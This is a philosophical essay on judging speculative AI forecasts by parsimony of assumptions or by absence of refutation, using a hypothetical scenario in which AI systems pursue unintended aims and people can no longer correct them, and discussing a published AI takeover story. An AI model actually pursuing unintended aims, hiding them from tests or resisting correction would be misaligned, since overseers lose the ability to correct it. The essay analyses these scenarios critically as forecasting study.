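# Few Assumptions or No Refutation: Two Criteria for Judging Speculative AI Scenarios

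## The two criteria and the terms they use

Much writing about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) takes the form of scenarios, which describe how the world might reach some outcome, such as a catastrophe, human survival, or another decade of steady progress. Nobody can check most scenarios in advance, so their defenders tend to rely on one of two criteria. Parsimony of assumptions means that a scenario needs few unlikely assumptions, or only mildly unlikely ones. Absence of refutation means that no accepted evidence or argument has shown a claim to be false.

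Both criteria can be applied to a scenario in which, by 2035, (A) AI systems do most AI research, (B) these systems pursue aims that their developers did not intend, and (C) people can no longer correct them. The headline claim is that people have lost control of AI. One defender says that the scenario requires nothing unlikely, because companies want to automate research, software often does things its makers did not intend, and people find it hard to change a system they depend on. Another defender says only that nobody has shown the scenario to be false.

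A person can accept either claim and reject the other. The claim that the scenario needs nothing unlikely is about how well it fits what we already know, and a critic can dispute it today by challenging A, B or C. The claim that nobody has refuted the scenario describes how the argument has gone so far, and it can be true either because the scenario has survived hard tests or because it has never faced one.

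All four combinations of the two verdicts occur. The forecast that people will still buy electrical products next year needs no unlikely assumption, and nothing has refuted it. Dewar, in *Assumption-Based Planning*, a guide to finding the weak points in plans, lists it among the things most of us take for granted. Dewar's main example is a plan for dinner on a restaurant patio. If both guests are free, the table is booked and the month has been dry, the plan needs no unlikely assumption, but rain at eight o'clock still refutes it. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, describe a forecast that had unlikely assumptions and also failed. In 1982 they asked professional forecasters about a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete break in diplomatic relations between the USA and the Soviet Union, both during 1983, and neither happened that year. Hopster (2022),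 in *Future value change*, borrows from the philosopher John Danaher a future in which the pleasure of scratching our knees is the only good that anyone recognises. This future needs many unlikely assumptions, since people would have to stop valuing friendship, health, knowledge and food, but nothing we know strictly rules it out.

### Scenarios and their assumptions

*Defining scenario* (Spaniol, 2018) builds a definition from those already in the scenario-planning literature. It defines a scenario as a story set in the future that refers to outside forces and should be possible and plausible. To judge such a story, one has to separate its headline claim from the steps that lead to it.

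Some details in the story are only illustrative. If the teller adds that the systems run in a data centre in Texas, the story would work just as well with the data centre in Norway. A load-bearing assumption (Dewar's term) is one that must be true for the headline claim to come true by the route described. A, B and C are all load-bearing. If A turns out false, the headline claim could still come true by another route, because people might also lose control of AI systems that do hardly any research.

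A special assumption is a load-bearing assumption that background knowledge, meaning whatever we already accept, does not make likely. Dewar has a similar category, the load-bearing assumption that is also "vulnerable". In the dinner example, both guests must be available on Friday. This is fairly likely if the dinner is for a spouse's birthday but not if it is a first date, because the background knowledge differs. So two people can read the same AI scenario and disagree about how many special assumptions it makes. Someone who thinks that present training methods normally produce unintended aims will not count B as special, but someone who thinks developers will have fixed the problem by 2035 will.

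Counting assumptions has two further weaknesses. First, some assumptions go unnoticed, as when Dewar's planner never thinks to ask whether the guest eats seafood. The loss-of-control scenario also assumes that investors keep paying, chip factories keep running and governments don't halt the work, but its short form mentions none of this. Second, anyone can lower the count by combining two assumptions into one sentence, which doesn't make the scenario any more likely. The count is a rough stand-in for what matters, which is how unlikely it is that all the assumptions hold.

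Philosophers mostly use "parsimony" for something slightly different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* separates elegance, roughly the number and complexity of a theory's hypotheses, from parsimony, roughly the number and complexity of the things it postulates. Parsimony of assumptions is closer to elegance in this sense. A theory can become less parsimonious in order to stay elegant. When astronomers postulated Neptune, they added a planet but could explain the wobbles in other planets' orbits without complicating the laws of motion. The entry also remarks, in a point that applies well here, that philosophers who appeal to simplicity seem to aim more at shifting the burden of proof than at refuting the less simple theory.

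### Refuted, possible, plausible, probable

A claim is refuted when accepted evidence or a sound argument shows it to be false. It is testable if someone could make an observation that might count against it. "Unrefuted" therefore describes both claims that have passed many tests and claims that nobody knows how to test.

*Towards a clarification of probability, possibility and plausibility* (van der Helm, 2006) pointed out that professional futurists often use "possible", "plausible" and "probable" interchangeably. The public seems to confuse the terms too. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, 2025) found that participants took "probable" and "plausible" to mean much the same. This is a problem for scenario methods that ask about plausibility to get people to think beyond what they find probable.

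A claim is possible, in the sense that matters for scenarios, if it may be true for all we know. Philosophers call this epistemic possibility and dispute how strictly to read it. "Plausible" has at least two definitions. The Hamburg climate research cluster CLICCS, in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, calls a climate future possible if it is consistent with the scientific understanding of climate and society, and plausible if we also expect it with "appreciable probability". On this definition, plausibility is a weak sort of probability. Hopster instead requires support. What he calls a realistic possibility must be compatible with background knowledge, a minimum he takes from the philosopher Gregor Betz, and must also have something in its favour, such as a well-understood mechanism or a historical precedent. The knee-scratching future is compatible with what we know but has nothing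 in its favour, so it is not a realistic possibility. *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (2013) similarly requires enough evidence for the scenario to count as something that could occur.

Hopster's version is easier to use for AI, since two people can agree that somebody has described a mechanism for B without agreeing on a probability. A claim is "probable" if its probability is high, which in ordinary speech means above one half. If nobody has refuted the loss-of-control scenario, it may be possible. A decent account of how B and C come about would make it plausible, but it could still be improbable.

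### The conjunction rule

A claim that two things are both true cannot be more probable than either of them alone:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

A and B together cannot be more probable than A alone, because A holds in every future where both hold. Tversky and Kahneman point out that this rule applies whether or not A and B are independent, and that it also holds in several alternatives to standard probability theory. The rule therefore still applies if a reader distrusts the arithmetic below.

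To get a figure one needs conditional probabilities. P(B | A) is the probability of B on the supposition that A is true, and

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives an example with real figures about an American chosen at random from those alive on January 1, 2000. The probability that this person was 75 or older was about 0.060, and the probability that someone of that age died during the year was 0.082. The probability that the person was 75 or older and died that year is the product of the two, about 0.005. Using the death rate for the whole population, 0.0087, instead of 0.082 would make the result more than nine times too low, because older people are more likely to die.

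The steps of an AI scenario may also make one another more likely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that A has probability 0.6, B has probability 0.5 if A is true, and C has probability 0.4 if A and B are both true. The whole scenario then has probability 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12, which is low even though each step looks plausible. Now suppose that B and C, judged without assuming anything else, have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.15. A critic who multiplied those by A's 0.6 would get 0.036, less than a third of the right answer.

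People often judge two events together to be more probable than one of them alone, even when they forecast for a living. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, for probabilities of events in 1983. One group judged a complete suspension of US–Soviet relations; the other judged the same suspension together with an invasion of Poland. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension with the invasion. The added cause made a better story, so the less probable event looked more than three times as probable. They attribute this to people's natural tendency to consider how likely the effect is given the cause, a higher figure that then raises their estimate for the pair. AI scenarios contain many causes that make good stories, so readers may make the same error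 when judging them.

The rule supports dropping a needless claim, but it doesn't support asserting that the claim is false. Sober (2026), in *Ockham's Razor*, calls the first a "razor of silence" and the second a "razor of denial". On the numbers above, dropping B from "A and B" raises the probability from 0.30 to 0.60. Replacing B with its denial gives "A, and the systems pursue only intended aims", which has the same probability as "A and B", 0.30.

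### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability of its denial. For the scenario at 0.12 they are 0.12 / 0.88, or about 0.136. When evidence E arrives for or against a claim H, Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

The first factor on the right is the prior odds, how likely H is compared with its denial before we consider E. The second is the likelihood ratio, how much more probable E is if H is true than if H is false. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, the prior odds that the American died in 2000 are about 0.0088. Being 75 or older is about ten times as common among those who died as among those who lived. Multiplying the two gives odds of 0.089, or a probability of 0.082, which matches the earlier death rate.

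Suppose the probability that AI systems will do at least half of AI research by 2032 is 0.95 if the AI scenario is true and 0.5 if it is false. If they do, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9, and the scenario's probability rises from 0.12 to about 0.21. If they do not, the ratio is 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1, and the probability falls to about 0.013. That is close to a refutation, but a strict refutation would need a ratio of zero. A milestone that is certain to be reached whether or not the scenario is true has a ratio of 1 and leaves the probability unchanged.

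In this Bayesian account, the two criteria affect different factors. Each special assumption lowers the prior odds because it multiplies the scenario's probability by a number well below 1. Surviving a test affects the likelihood ratio, and it counts for more the harder the test would be to pass if the scenario were false. If there has been no test, there is no new evidence and the odds don't change. The fact that nobody has refuted a scenario can therefore be strong support or none at all, depending on what tests people have tried.

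The division is only approximate. Huemer (2009) argues in *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?* that simple theories also tend to gain through the likelihoods, because they fit fewer possible observations. Suppose a simple theory allows two outcomes, a complex one allows those two and two more, and the allowed outcomes are equally likely under each theory. If one of the shared outcomes occurs, its probability was ½ under the simple theory and ¼ under the complex one, so the evidence supports the simple theory twice as strongly, even if the two were equally probable beforehand. For the same reason, a scenario loose enough to fit whatever happens gains less support from the evidence than a stricter scenario that also fits it.

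A scenario can be more probable than its rival and still be unlikely. Sober warns against confusing arguments that make a hypothesis relatively more plausible with arguments that make it plausible outright. For example, a scenario with a probability of 0.12 is twice as probable as a rival at 0.06, but both will probably turn out false.

Some philosophers reject the Bayesian account of simplicity. In 1921 the statisticians Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed giving simpler equations higher priors. Karl Popper, the philosopher of refutation, later replied that simpler theories are often less probable. He had a point, because every straight line also belongs to a wider family of curves, so by the conjunction rule "it is a line" cannot be more probable than "it is one of those curves". Huemer avoids this by stipulating that the curves must actually bend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's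 *Notes to Bayesian Epistemology* records objections from Malcolm Forster and Sober, who prefer to tie simplicity to accurate prediction. Sober has also long held that an appeal to parsimony is only as good as the facts about the particular subject that support it. If he is right, we have no reason to favor an AI scenario for making few assumptions until someone explains why, in the case of AI, fewer assumptions make a scenario more likely to be true.

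### Why AI scenarios are hard to test

A doctor who uses Bayes' rule on a blood test can look up how often the test comes out positive in people with and without the disease. A forecaster has no such tables for the loss-of-control scenario. It is set in 2035, so we can't yet observe whether it comes true, and it would happen only once. Tversky and Kahneman note that the laws of probability apply to unique events too, so a forecaster may still put a number on the scenario, but can't check that number by counting how often the scenario comes true in similar worlds. Even the outcome would be weak evidence about the number. If people are still in control at the end of 2035, a forecaster who said 1% will have given that result a probability of 0.99, and one who said 12% will have given it 0.88, a likelihood ratio of 1.125.

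Safety also limits how C can be tested. The direct test is to let a system with unintended aims run until people try to correct it, and see whether they fail. If the scenario is right, the experimenters cannot end the experiment. They can try the same thing on weaker systems in a closed setting, but this requires the further assumption that weak systems are a good guide to strong ones.

Parts of the scenario should be visible before 2035. For example, people can measure the share of AI research that AI systems do. Dewar would call a threshold on that share a signpost, an event that warns planners when an assumption is failing. People disagree about whether such checks add up to a test of the whole scenario.

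## The case for crediting scenarios that need few unlikely assumptions

A forecaster who can't test the loss-of-control scenario before 2035 can still ask which assumptions must hold for it to come true, and how likely they are. Each assumption the scenario depends on is another way for it to fail. A scenario that relies on a few likely assumptions therefore deserves more credit than one that relies on several unlikely ones. This argument relies on little more than arithmetic. It is weaker when people extend it to other kinds of simplicity, or count assumptions without asking how likely each one is.

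### Three things called simplicity

People call a scenario simple if it makes few assumptions, involves few kinds of thing, or follows a simple law. The conjunction rule supports only the preference for fewer assumptions. It applies only when one claim contains another, as "A and B" contains A. A theory with fewer kinds of thing or a simpler law usually contradicts its rival, so neither contains the other and the rule can't rank them.

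Biologists had a dispute of this sort about why areas on either side of a natural barrier have different species. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Darwin and Wallace supposed that species spread slowly into new areas and then evolved apart. In the 1950s Croizat argued that the land itself had moved, as geologists now accept, and had raised barriers between populations that once lived together. His theory needed an extra kind of thing, such as moving plates, so by that standard it was less simple than theirs. But he also rejected their assumption that the geography had stayed put, so his theory was not just theirs with a claim added.

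It can also be unclear how many things a theory involves. Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, asks whether a gas is simpler as one continuous fluid or as about 10²⁴ molecules. The fluid looks like one thing, but we can divide it endlessly, so it also has infinitely many parts. Lange (2022) reports that Huemer and Sober both examined whether the best scientific grounds for preferring simple theories carry over to philosophy, and both reached negative conclusions. A story about one runaway AI system is no more probable than a story about thousands merely because it involves fewer systems.

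The statistician Harold Jeffreys gave simpler laws higher prior probabilities. He scored a law by adding the order, the degree and the sizes of the coefficients in its equation, and each extra point halved the law's prior probability. But the score depends on how one writes the equation. Norton recalls that in 1919 newspapers reported that no more than twelve people could understand Einstein's general theory of relativity. By 1973 the standard textbook called it the simplest of all physical theories when stated in geometric language. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) similarly notes that an equation can be simple in one coordinate system and complicated in another. Exponential growth in a measure of AI progress is a straight line on a logarithmic scale and an ever steeper curve on an ordinary one.

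Trying the simple law first is practical because, if it is wrong, scientists need fewer observations to find out. In 1929, Hubble proposed that galaxies recede at speeds proportional to their distance. He could have fitted a far more complicated curve, but such a curve can bend to fit almost any data, so astronomers would have needed many more observations to find out that it was wrong. Popper valued simple hypotheses for this reason. Trying them first is good advice even if simple laws are true no more often than complicated ones, so this argument gives us no reason to think a simple forecast is more likely to be true.

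### Why the number of assumptions can mislead

Even with assumptions, the conjunction rule alone ranks two scenarios only when one makes all the assumptions of the other and then some. For any other pair we need probabilities. Suppose one scenario has eight assumptions, each with a probability of 0.95 given the ones before it, and another has three, each with a probability of 0.5 given the ones before it:

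0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66

0.5³ = 0.125

The scenario with eight assumptions is about five times as probable. It would need 41 assumptions, each with a probability of 0.95, before it became less probable than the one with three. So preferring the scenario with fewer assumptions is good advice only if the assumptions are about equally likely.

The least likely assumption deserves the most attention. The invented probabilities used earlier, 0.6 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.4 for C, give the whole scenario a probability of 0.12. Showing that A's probability is 0.9 would raise the total to 0.18, while showing that C's is 0.9 would raise it to 0.27. If a good argument showed that C's probability was only 0.04, the total would fall to 0.012, and even certainty about both A and B would raise it only to 0.04.

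### The penalty on flexible hypotheses

The advantage that evidence gives to hypotheses allowing few outcomes, mentioned earlier, can be large. Suppose an experiment has ten possible outcomes. One hypothesis predicts the fourth outcome and nothing else, while a flexible hypothesis allows all ten and treats them as equally likely. If the fourth outcome occurs, its probability was 1 on the strict hypothesis and 0.1 on the flexible one:

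1 / 0.1 = 10

The evidence favors the strict hypothesis by 10 to 1. Any other outcome would have refuted it.

Bayes' rule penalizes flexible hypotheses without a special rule against complexity. Suppose a hypothesis has a dial with ten settings, each of which predicts a different outcome. Bayes' rule makes us average over all the settings we thought possible before the experiment, and nine of the ten were wrong, so we can't turn the dial to the right setting afterward and claim a perfect prediction. *It's all in your head* (2026) contrasts this automatic penalty with the older approach of Wrinch and Jeffreys, who explicitly built the preference for simple laws into the priors.

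The penalty can outweigh a better fit. Suppose each setting of the dial now gives its favored outcome a probability of 0.9 and splits the remaining 0.1 evenly among the other nine, while the strict hypothesis gives the fourth outcome a probability of 0.7. If the fourth outcome occurs, the flexible hypothesis with its dial at four fits better than the strict one, at 0.9 against 0.7. But averaged over all ten settings, the flexible hypothesis still gives that outcome a probability of 0.1, so the evidence favors the strict hypothesis by 7 to 1.

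A precise prediction isn't worth much if the forecaster made it precise by guessing. If the prior odds of the strict hypothesis against the flexible one were 1 to 10, a successful prediction that is ten times as likely under the strict hypothesis only makes them equally probable. A writer can make an AI scenario more precise by adding special assumptions, but this lowers its prior odds, which may cancel whatever it later gains.

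The penalty applies to the loss-of-control scenario if its defenders could fit it to any result. Suppose researchers test AI systems for unintended aims and find bad behavior. This finding supports the scenario if its defenders predicted bad behavior, but supports it less if they would also have accepted good behavior, on the ground that the systems were hiding their aims.

Not every Bayesian thinks this matters much outside physics. *Bayes, Jeffreys, Prior Distributions and the Philosophy of Statistics* (2010) calls Ockham's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses, "at best an irrelevance" in social science problems, and warns that it can lead people to accept models that leave out important features. The warning applies to AI scenarios because they are partly about companies, governments and voters. A model of how people respond to AI that includes only one factor is probably missing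 something. The arithmetic of the penalty still holds, but it compares only the hypotheses people have proposed, and all of them may be too simple.

### How added detail misleads forecasters

In the 1983 study described earlier, experienced forecasters gave a higher average probability to a break in US–Soviet relations when the scenario also included an invasion of Poland, even though an extra assumption should lower a scenario's probability. Each forecaster saw only one version and chose a probability from a nine-point scale that ran from less than 0.01% to 50% or more. Tversky and Kahneman don't report how many people were in each group.

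Other questions in the study gave similar results. The forecasters put the probability of a 30% fall in American oil consumption at 0.22%, and the probability of the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices at 0.36%. A separate sample of 245 Canadian undergraduates gave a probability of 2.2% to a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than a thousand people, and 3.1% to a flood with the same death toll caused by an earthquake in California. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became well known for writing about AI catastrophe, applied the finding to futurists in his post *Conjunction Fallacy*, asking readers how many details their favorite futurist adds to a prediction.

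The main criticism of these findings comes from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer. He argues that people reason better about frequencies than about probabilities, and that the error largely disappears when the question asks for a count. Tversky and Kahneman's own results partly support him. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Of 147 students, 65% gave a higher figure for the second group, which is impossible because the second group is part of the first. When the question asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% made the error. The error rate fell to 11% among students who also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55.

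Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, sympathizes with Gigerenzer's way of thinking but much less with his attempt to overturn the original findings. This seems right for AI scenarios, which usually reach readers in the form that leads to errors, as a story about one future with a probability attached. Gigerenzer's point suggests a remedy. A reader can imagine a hundred possible futures, ask in how many of them AI systems do most AI research by 2035, and then ask in how many of those the systems also pursue unintended aims. The second number can't exceed the first, and few people would give an answer in which it did.

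The forecasters can't have taken "a break in relations" to mean a break without an invasion, as some critics suspect, because nobody who judged the break alone had seen any mention of an invasion. Misunderstanding the word "probable" wouldn't explain why students made the same error when Tversky and Kahneman had them bet on rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. A student won $25 if the chosen sequence turned up. Of the 125 who played for real money, 65% chose green-red-green-red-red-red over red-green-red-red-red, even though the longer sequence could win only if the shorter one did too.

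A more charitable explanation is that the forecasters learned something from the added detail. Perhaps those who saw only the break in relations never thought of Poland, and would have raised their estimate if reminded of it. In that case, their estimate for the break alone was too low. The two averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which one was wrong. A detailed AI scenario can likewise draw attention to a route that readers had overlooked, which is a good reason for them to raise their estimate of the headline claim. But the detailed story can never be more probable than the headline claim on its own.

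### Illustrative details and load-bearing assumptions

Yudkowsky has since written a detailed story of his own. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares, who also works on AI risk, tell how an AI called Sable causes the end of humanity. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, on the book's website, they concede that every detail is a chance for the story to be wrong. They set it in the near future because such a story is easier to write, and say they are uncertain how soon anything like it will happen. They say the case for their conclusion rests on the arguments in the book's first part.

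If this is right, multiplying the probabilities of everything in the story would be a mistake. Ten arbitrary details, each with a probability of 0.5, would bring the probability of the exact story below one in a thousand without making the headline claim any less likely. Yudkowsky and Soares list other ways the story could have begun, and they expect all of them to end the same way. Researchers might find a breakthrough in long-term memory, or progress might stall for years before a new algorithm restarts it. AI might also spread gradually through the economy without a breakthrough, until the systems could push people aside by acting together.

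One can test whether a claim is load-bearing by supposing it is false and checking whether the argument for the headline claim still works. The argument still works if Sable has a different name or the story has a different date. However the story begins, though, the argument fails if AI turns out to be too weak to take over or easy to align, meaning easy to give the aims its developers intended. Yudkowsky and Soares say that people who write optimistic stories tend to make the AI unrealistically powerless or unrealistically easy to align. A critic should concentrate on whether AI will be hard to align and powerful enough to take over, and gains little from showing that some turn in Sable's story is unlikely.

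Their defense also depends on the claim that almost all routes lead to the same end, which one story can't support. Yudkowsky and Soares say that ten or a hundred stories would be more convincing, but that they had no room for them. They also say that some readers find the danger more real once they vividly imagine one path to ruin. The forecasting experiment shows that vividness could have this effect whether or not the danger is real, so a reader who felt more worried after reading about Sable should go back and check the arguments in the first part.

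### Splitting, merging and hiding assumptions

The arithmetic shows why merging assumptions, as noted earlier, makes a scenario no likelier. We could merge A and B into one claim, that by 2035 AI systems with unintended aims do most AI research. The loss-of-control scenario would then have two assumptions. We could also split A into the claim that AI systems are able to do most AI research and the claim that companies let them, which would give it four. If the split parts have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.8, the three versions come to

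0.30 × 0.4 = 0.12

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12

0.75 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12

Splitting and merging change the count but not the product, as long as each probability takes the earlier assumptions as given.

In practice people don't judge so consistently. A cautious person who gives every step a probability of 0.8 will get 0.51 for a scenario told in three steps and 0.11 for the same scenario told in ten. A critic can therefore make a scenario look improbable by dividing it into many steps, and a defender can do the reverse. Estimating the probability with both few and many steps helps reveal this problem. If the answers differ widely, at least one is wrong, and the estimator should look for the step that caused the gap.

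Hidden assumptions are harder to deal with. A short argument often sounds strong because the speaker and the audience share unstated premises, but leaving a premise out doesn't make it more likely to be true. Suppose the loss-of-control scenario's three unstated assumptions, about investors, chip factories and governments, each have a probability of 0.9 given the ones before. The probability that all three hold is about 0.73, which lowers the scenario's probability from 0.12 to about 0.09.

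Whether to do this multiplication depends on what the forecaster's estimate already includes. If the forecaster arrived at 0.6 for A after considering wars, crashes and bans, multiplying would count those risks twice. But if the forecaster imagined a world where everything carries on as now, the 0.6 is the probability of A given that nothing interferes, and it needs the correction. Writing down the background conditions is the only way to tell which case applies. Showing the list to somebody who doesn't share the forecaster's view of AI also helps, since that person is more likely to notice what the forecaster took for granted. The two of them will still miss some assumptions, so the figure is likely to be somewhat too high.

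### Simplicity as a stand-in for background facts

The most serious objection is that simplicity alone doesn't support an explanation. Norton asks us to imagine finding a line of bird prints on a smooth beach, left, right, left, right. We conclude that one bird made them. This is the simplest explanation, and Newton's rule that we should admit no more causes than we need seems to justify it. Further on, tracks crisscross the whole beach. By the same rule, a single bird made all of these too, but hardly anyone would believe that. We get both cases right because we know that one-legged birds that hop in each other's footsteps are rare and that flocks are common.

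Norton concludes that whenever simplicity leads us to the truth, it is shorthand for facts like these. This is close to Sober's view, and Norton quotes him from 1988: "Appeal to simplicity is a surrogate for stating an empirical background theory."

This is a problem for forecasts about unprecedented technology, where we have few background facts. One of Newton's own examples was that we should assign the same cause to the light of a kitchen fire and the light of the sun. He was wrong, because the sun shines by nuclear fusion, but the inference looked safe when nobody knew of any process other than burning that could produce such intense light. Some people say the simplest assumption is that humans will correct future AI systems as they correct software today, and they are relying on facts about today's software. Others say it is that a more capable species displaces a less capable one, which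 relies on facts about animals. Neither group can say how far those facts apply to AI, and calling an assumption simple hides that uncertainty.

The objection doesn't affect the conjunction rule, which holds whatever the facts about birds or AI. Background facts matter when we estimate how likely each assumption is. Suppose the evidence allows a probability from 0.5 to 0.7 for A, from 0.3 to 0.7 for B given A, and from 0.1 to 0.7 for C given both. The scenario's probability could then be anywhere from 0.015 to 0.34, and reporting only 0.12 hides how wide that range is. The breakdown is still useful because it shows that most of the uncertainty comes from C, so a better argument about C would narrow the range most.

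### Declining to assert a claim and denying it

Sober's razor of silence and razor of denial differ roughly as agnosticism and atheism do, according to Fleig-Goldstein's seminar notes on Sober's work. The chemist Lavoisier used the razor of denial. He argued that if chemists could explain everything without phlogiston, the substance that was supposed to escape from things as they burned, then it almost certainly did not exist. He was right, but he needed evidence about burning to reach that conclusion. The psychologist B. F. Skinner was more careful about inner mental states and used the razor of silence. According to Sober's entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Skinner's method was to say nothing about whether they exist, because he thought they add nothing to the link between stimulus and response.

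The same entry describes a dispute about chimpanzees in which both sides appeal to simplicity. Chimpanzees that want food learn to reach for it in ways the experimenter can't see. Skeptics say the chimpanzees need only learn how experimenters behave, so we need not suppose that they form beliefs about what people see. Their opponents reply that this requires a different explanation for each experiment, whereas a single ability to read minds would explain them all. Which theory is simpler depends on whether one counts the abilities attributed to chimpanzees, where the skeptics have fewer, or the explanations required, where their opponents do.

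Much the same argument applies to assumption B. If a skeptic shows that researchers can explain everything present AI systems do without crediting them with aims of their own, the skeptic may leave B out of an account of those systems. But the skeptic needs a positive reason, such as a training method that works, to forecast that the systems of 2035 will pursue only the aims their developers intended. Similarly, a defender of the scenario can leave such a method out of the forecast because nobody needs to assume it will exist, but the defender still has to argue that developers won't find one.

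## The case for crediting scenarios only with not having been refuted

Somebody who finds the figures for A, B and C too arbitrary to multiply can ask the more modest question of whether anyone has shown the loss-of-control scenario to be false. If nobody has, we still have to decide how much credit the scenario earns for that. For Karl Popper, a claim earns credit only by surviving tests that could have refuted it, so the scenario has earned almost nothing so far. The philosopher Gregor Betz is more permissive and counts a scenario as possible until someone shows that it conflicts with what we already know. Policymakers should therefore already hear about this one, by his standard.

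### Popper on surviving tests

Popper started from a problem that David Hume raised in the eighteenth century. When we use past experience to predict the future, we assume that the future will resemble the past, and we can't support that assumption from experience without relying on it. Norton recounts in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism* that Bertrand Russell and Hans Reichenbach accepted Hume's argument but looked for ways to keep inferring from experience. Popper concluded that science had to manage without such inferences.

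In Popper's account, scientists propose a theory, deduce predictions from it and check them. A failed prediction refutes the theory by deduction alone, while a successful one only means that they have found no reason to discard it yet. Popper called a theory that keeps passing severe tests "corroborated", which he meant as a report on its past performance. He denied that successful predictions could show theories to be true "or even as merely 'probable'".

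A successful prediction also has to be risky to count in a theory's favor, meaning that without the theory we would have expected a result that the theory rules out. Popper's example was Einstein's general theory of relativity, which predicted how far the sun's gravity would bend starlight. Astronomers measured the bending during the 1919 eclipse and could have found that Einstein was wrong.

The loss-of-control scenario as a whole has not faced such a test, because 2035 has not come. Its defenders could partly corroborate it sooner, but only by correctly predicting something that other people don't expect.

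### Why Popper preferred improbable claims

Popper valued simple laws because observations can refute them easily. Any two points on a graph lie on a straight line, so a third point could refute a straight-line law, while a law that allows any upright parabola could survive until the fourth. He accepted that simple laws are less probable, since a law that forbids more has more ways to be wrong.

Popper's preference for bold claims seems to contradict the case for few assumptions. A forecaster who adds B and C to A lowers the scenario's probability from 0.6 to 0.12 and makes it easier to refute, because any of the three could now fail. These additions weaken the scenario according to the conjunction argument, but seem to improve it by Popper's standard.

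Most of the conflict comes from using "simple" to describe both laws and lists of assumptions. A simple law is a strong claim that excludes many possibilities, but a scenario with few assumptions leaves many open and is therefore a weak claim. Popper's account and the conjunction argument rank claims the same way by probability. Their recommendations differ because someone choosing what to test wants a claim that will fail quickly if it is wrong, while someone choosing what to rely on wants one that is unlikely to fail.

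Adding a date to a prediction makes it easier to refute but can't make it more probable. "People will lose control of AI one day" is true whenever "people will lose control of AI by 2035" is true, so it must be at least as probable. Yet nobody can ever refute the undated claim by waiting, since there is always more time for it to come true. In a passage reproduced in a philosophy forum's thread *karl popper summoning demons*, Popper discusses an extreme example, the claim that there is a spell for summoning the devil. Most of us find this absurd, but no observation could refute it, because we can't try every spell.

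Some of the conflict remains, because Popper didn't consider high probability a merit in a theory. He would not have ranked AI scenarios by probability, even for someone who had to plan for them.

### Norton's criticisms

Norton's main objection to Popper is that science depends on inferences from experience throughout, so an account that leaves them out was bound to fail. He adds an objection from the philosopher Wesley Salmon: we act on a prediction because we think it is likely to come true, and Popper gives us no reason to think so. Norton's example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. It would struggle to persuade anyone to cut emissions if all it could say for its predictions was that nobody had refuted them yet. A government deciding whether to restrict AI research would likewise need a reason to think that predictions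 about AI were likely to come true. A follower of Popper might suggest acting on the best-tested theory, but that assumes that theories which have done well will go on doing well, which is the kind of inference Popper wanted to avoid. I think Salmon's objection succeeds against using corroboration, Popper's term for how well a theory has stood up to tests, as a guide to action.

Norton also points out that we can't recognize a risky prediction without judging what we should have expected otherwise. That judgment is itself an inference from experience. Forecasters who disagree about how fast AI would progress if a scenario were false will also disagree about whether its successful predictions were risky.

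Another of his objections is that a theory's success can lend credit to parts of it that the tests didn't support. Newton's mechanics passed tests for centuries, but this was no evidence for the state of absolute rest that Newton also posited. The same mistake is possible with an AI scenario. Suppose A comes true and AI systems do most AI research. On the earlier figures, the probability of the whole scenario rises from 0.12 to 0.20, entirely because A can no longer fail. B and C still have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4. A defender who says the scenario "has been right so far" may lead listeners to think that B and C have become more likely.

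Refutations can be mistaken too. In 1925 Dayton Miller, then president of the American Physical Society, reported experiments that contradicted Einstein's special theory of relativity. Popper admired Einstein for conceding that the theory could not survive if Miller's results held up. Norton adds that Einstein thought there was practically no chance that Miller was right, gave technical reasons, and said he would happily bet on it. In 1913 Einstein and Michele Besso had calculated that an early version of general relativity explained only 18 of the 43 seconds of arc per century by which Mercury's orbit departed from expectation, yet Einstein defended that version for two more years. So even in Popper's favorite case, someone had to judge how reliable the apparent refutation was.

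These criticisms do less to weaken the idea that surviving a hard test deserves some credit. Norton mainly objects that Popper tried to do without inferences from experience. If we allow those inferences, along with judgments of probability, we can work out how much credit survival deserves.

### Possible until shown otherwise

Betz developed the permissive view for climate policy, where scientists must decide which futures to present to governments. Curry (2010), a climate scientist writing on her blog, describes the two methods he compared. Under modal inductivism, a statement about the future counts as possible only if we can infer from our background knowledge that it is possible. Under modal falsificationism, we may also accept scenarios that somebody made up, as long as nobody can show that they are incompatible with background knowledge. Under this second method, we invent as many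 scenarios as we can, in any way we like, and then try to discard the impossible ones.

Betz's best evidence against the inductivist method is a mistake in the IPCC's 2001 report, described in *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning* (Betz 2016). The IPCC took its range of future sea-level rise entirely from climate models that left out the melting of the polar ice sheets, which scientists already knew could matter a great deal. The IPCC therefore gave governments the rises that the models had produced and ignored larger ones that nobody had ruled out. Betz calls this error the verificationist fallacy, which means treating whatever nobody has shown to be possible as if it had been shown to be impossible.

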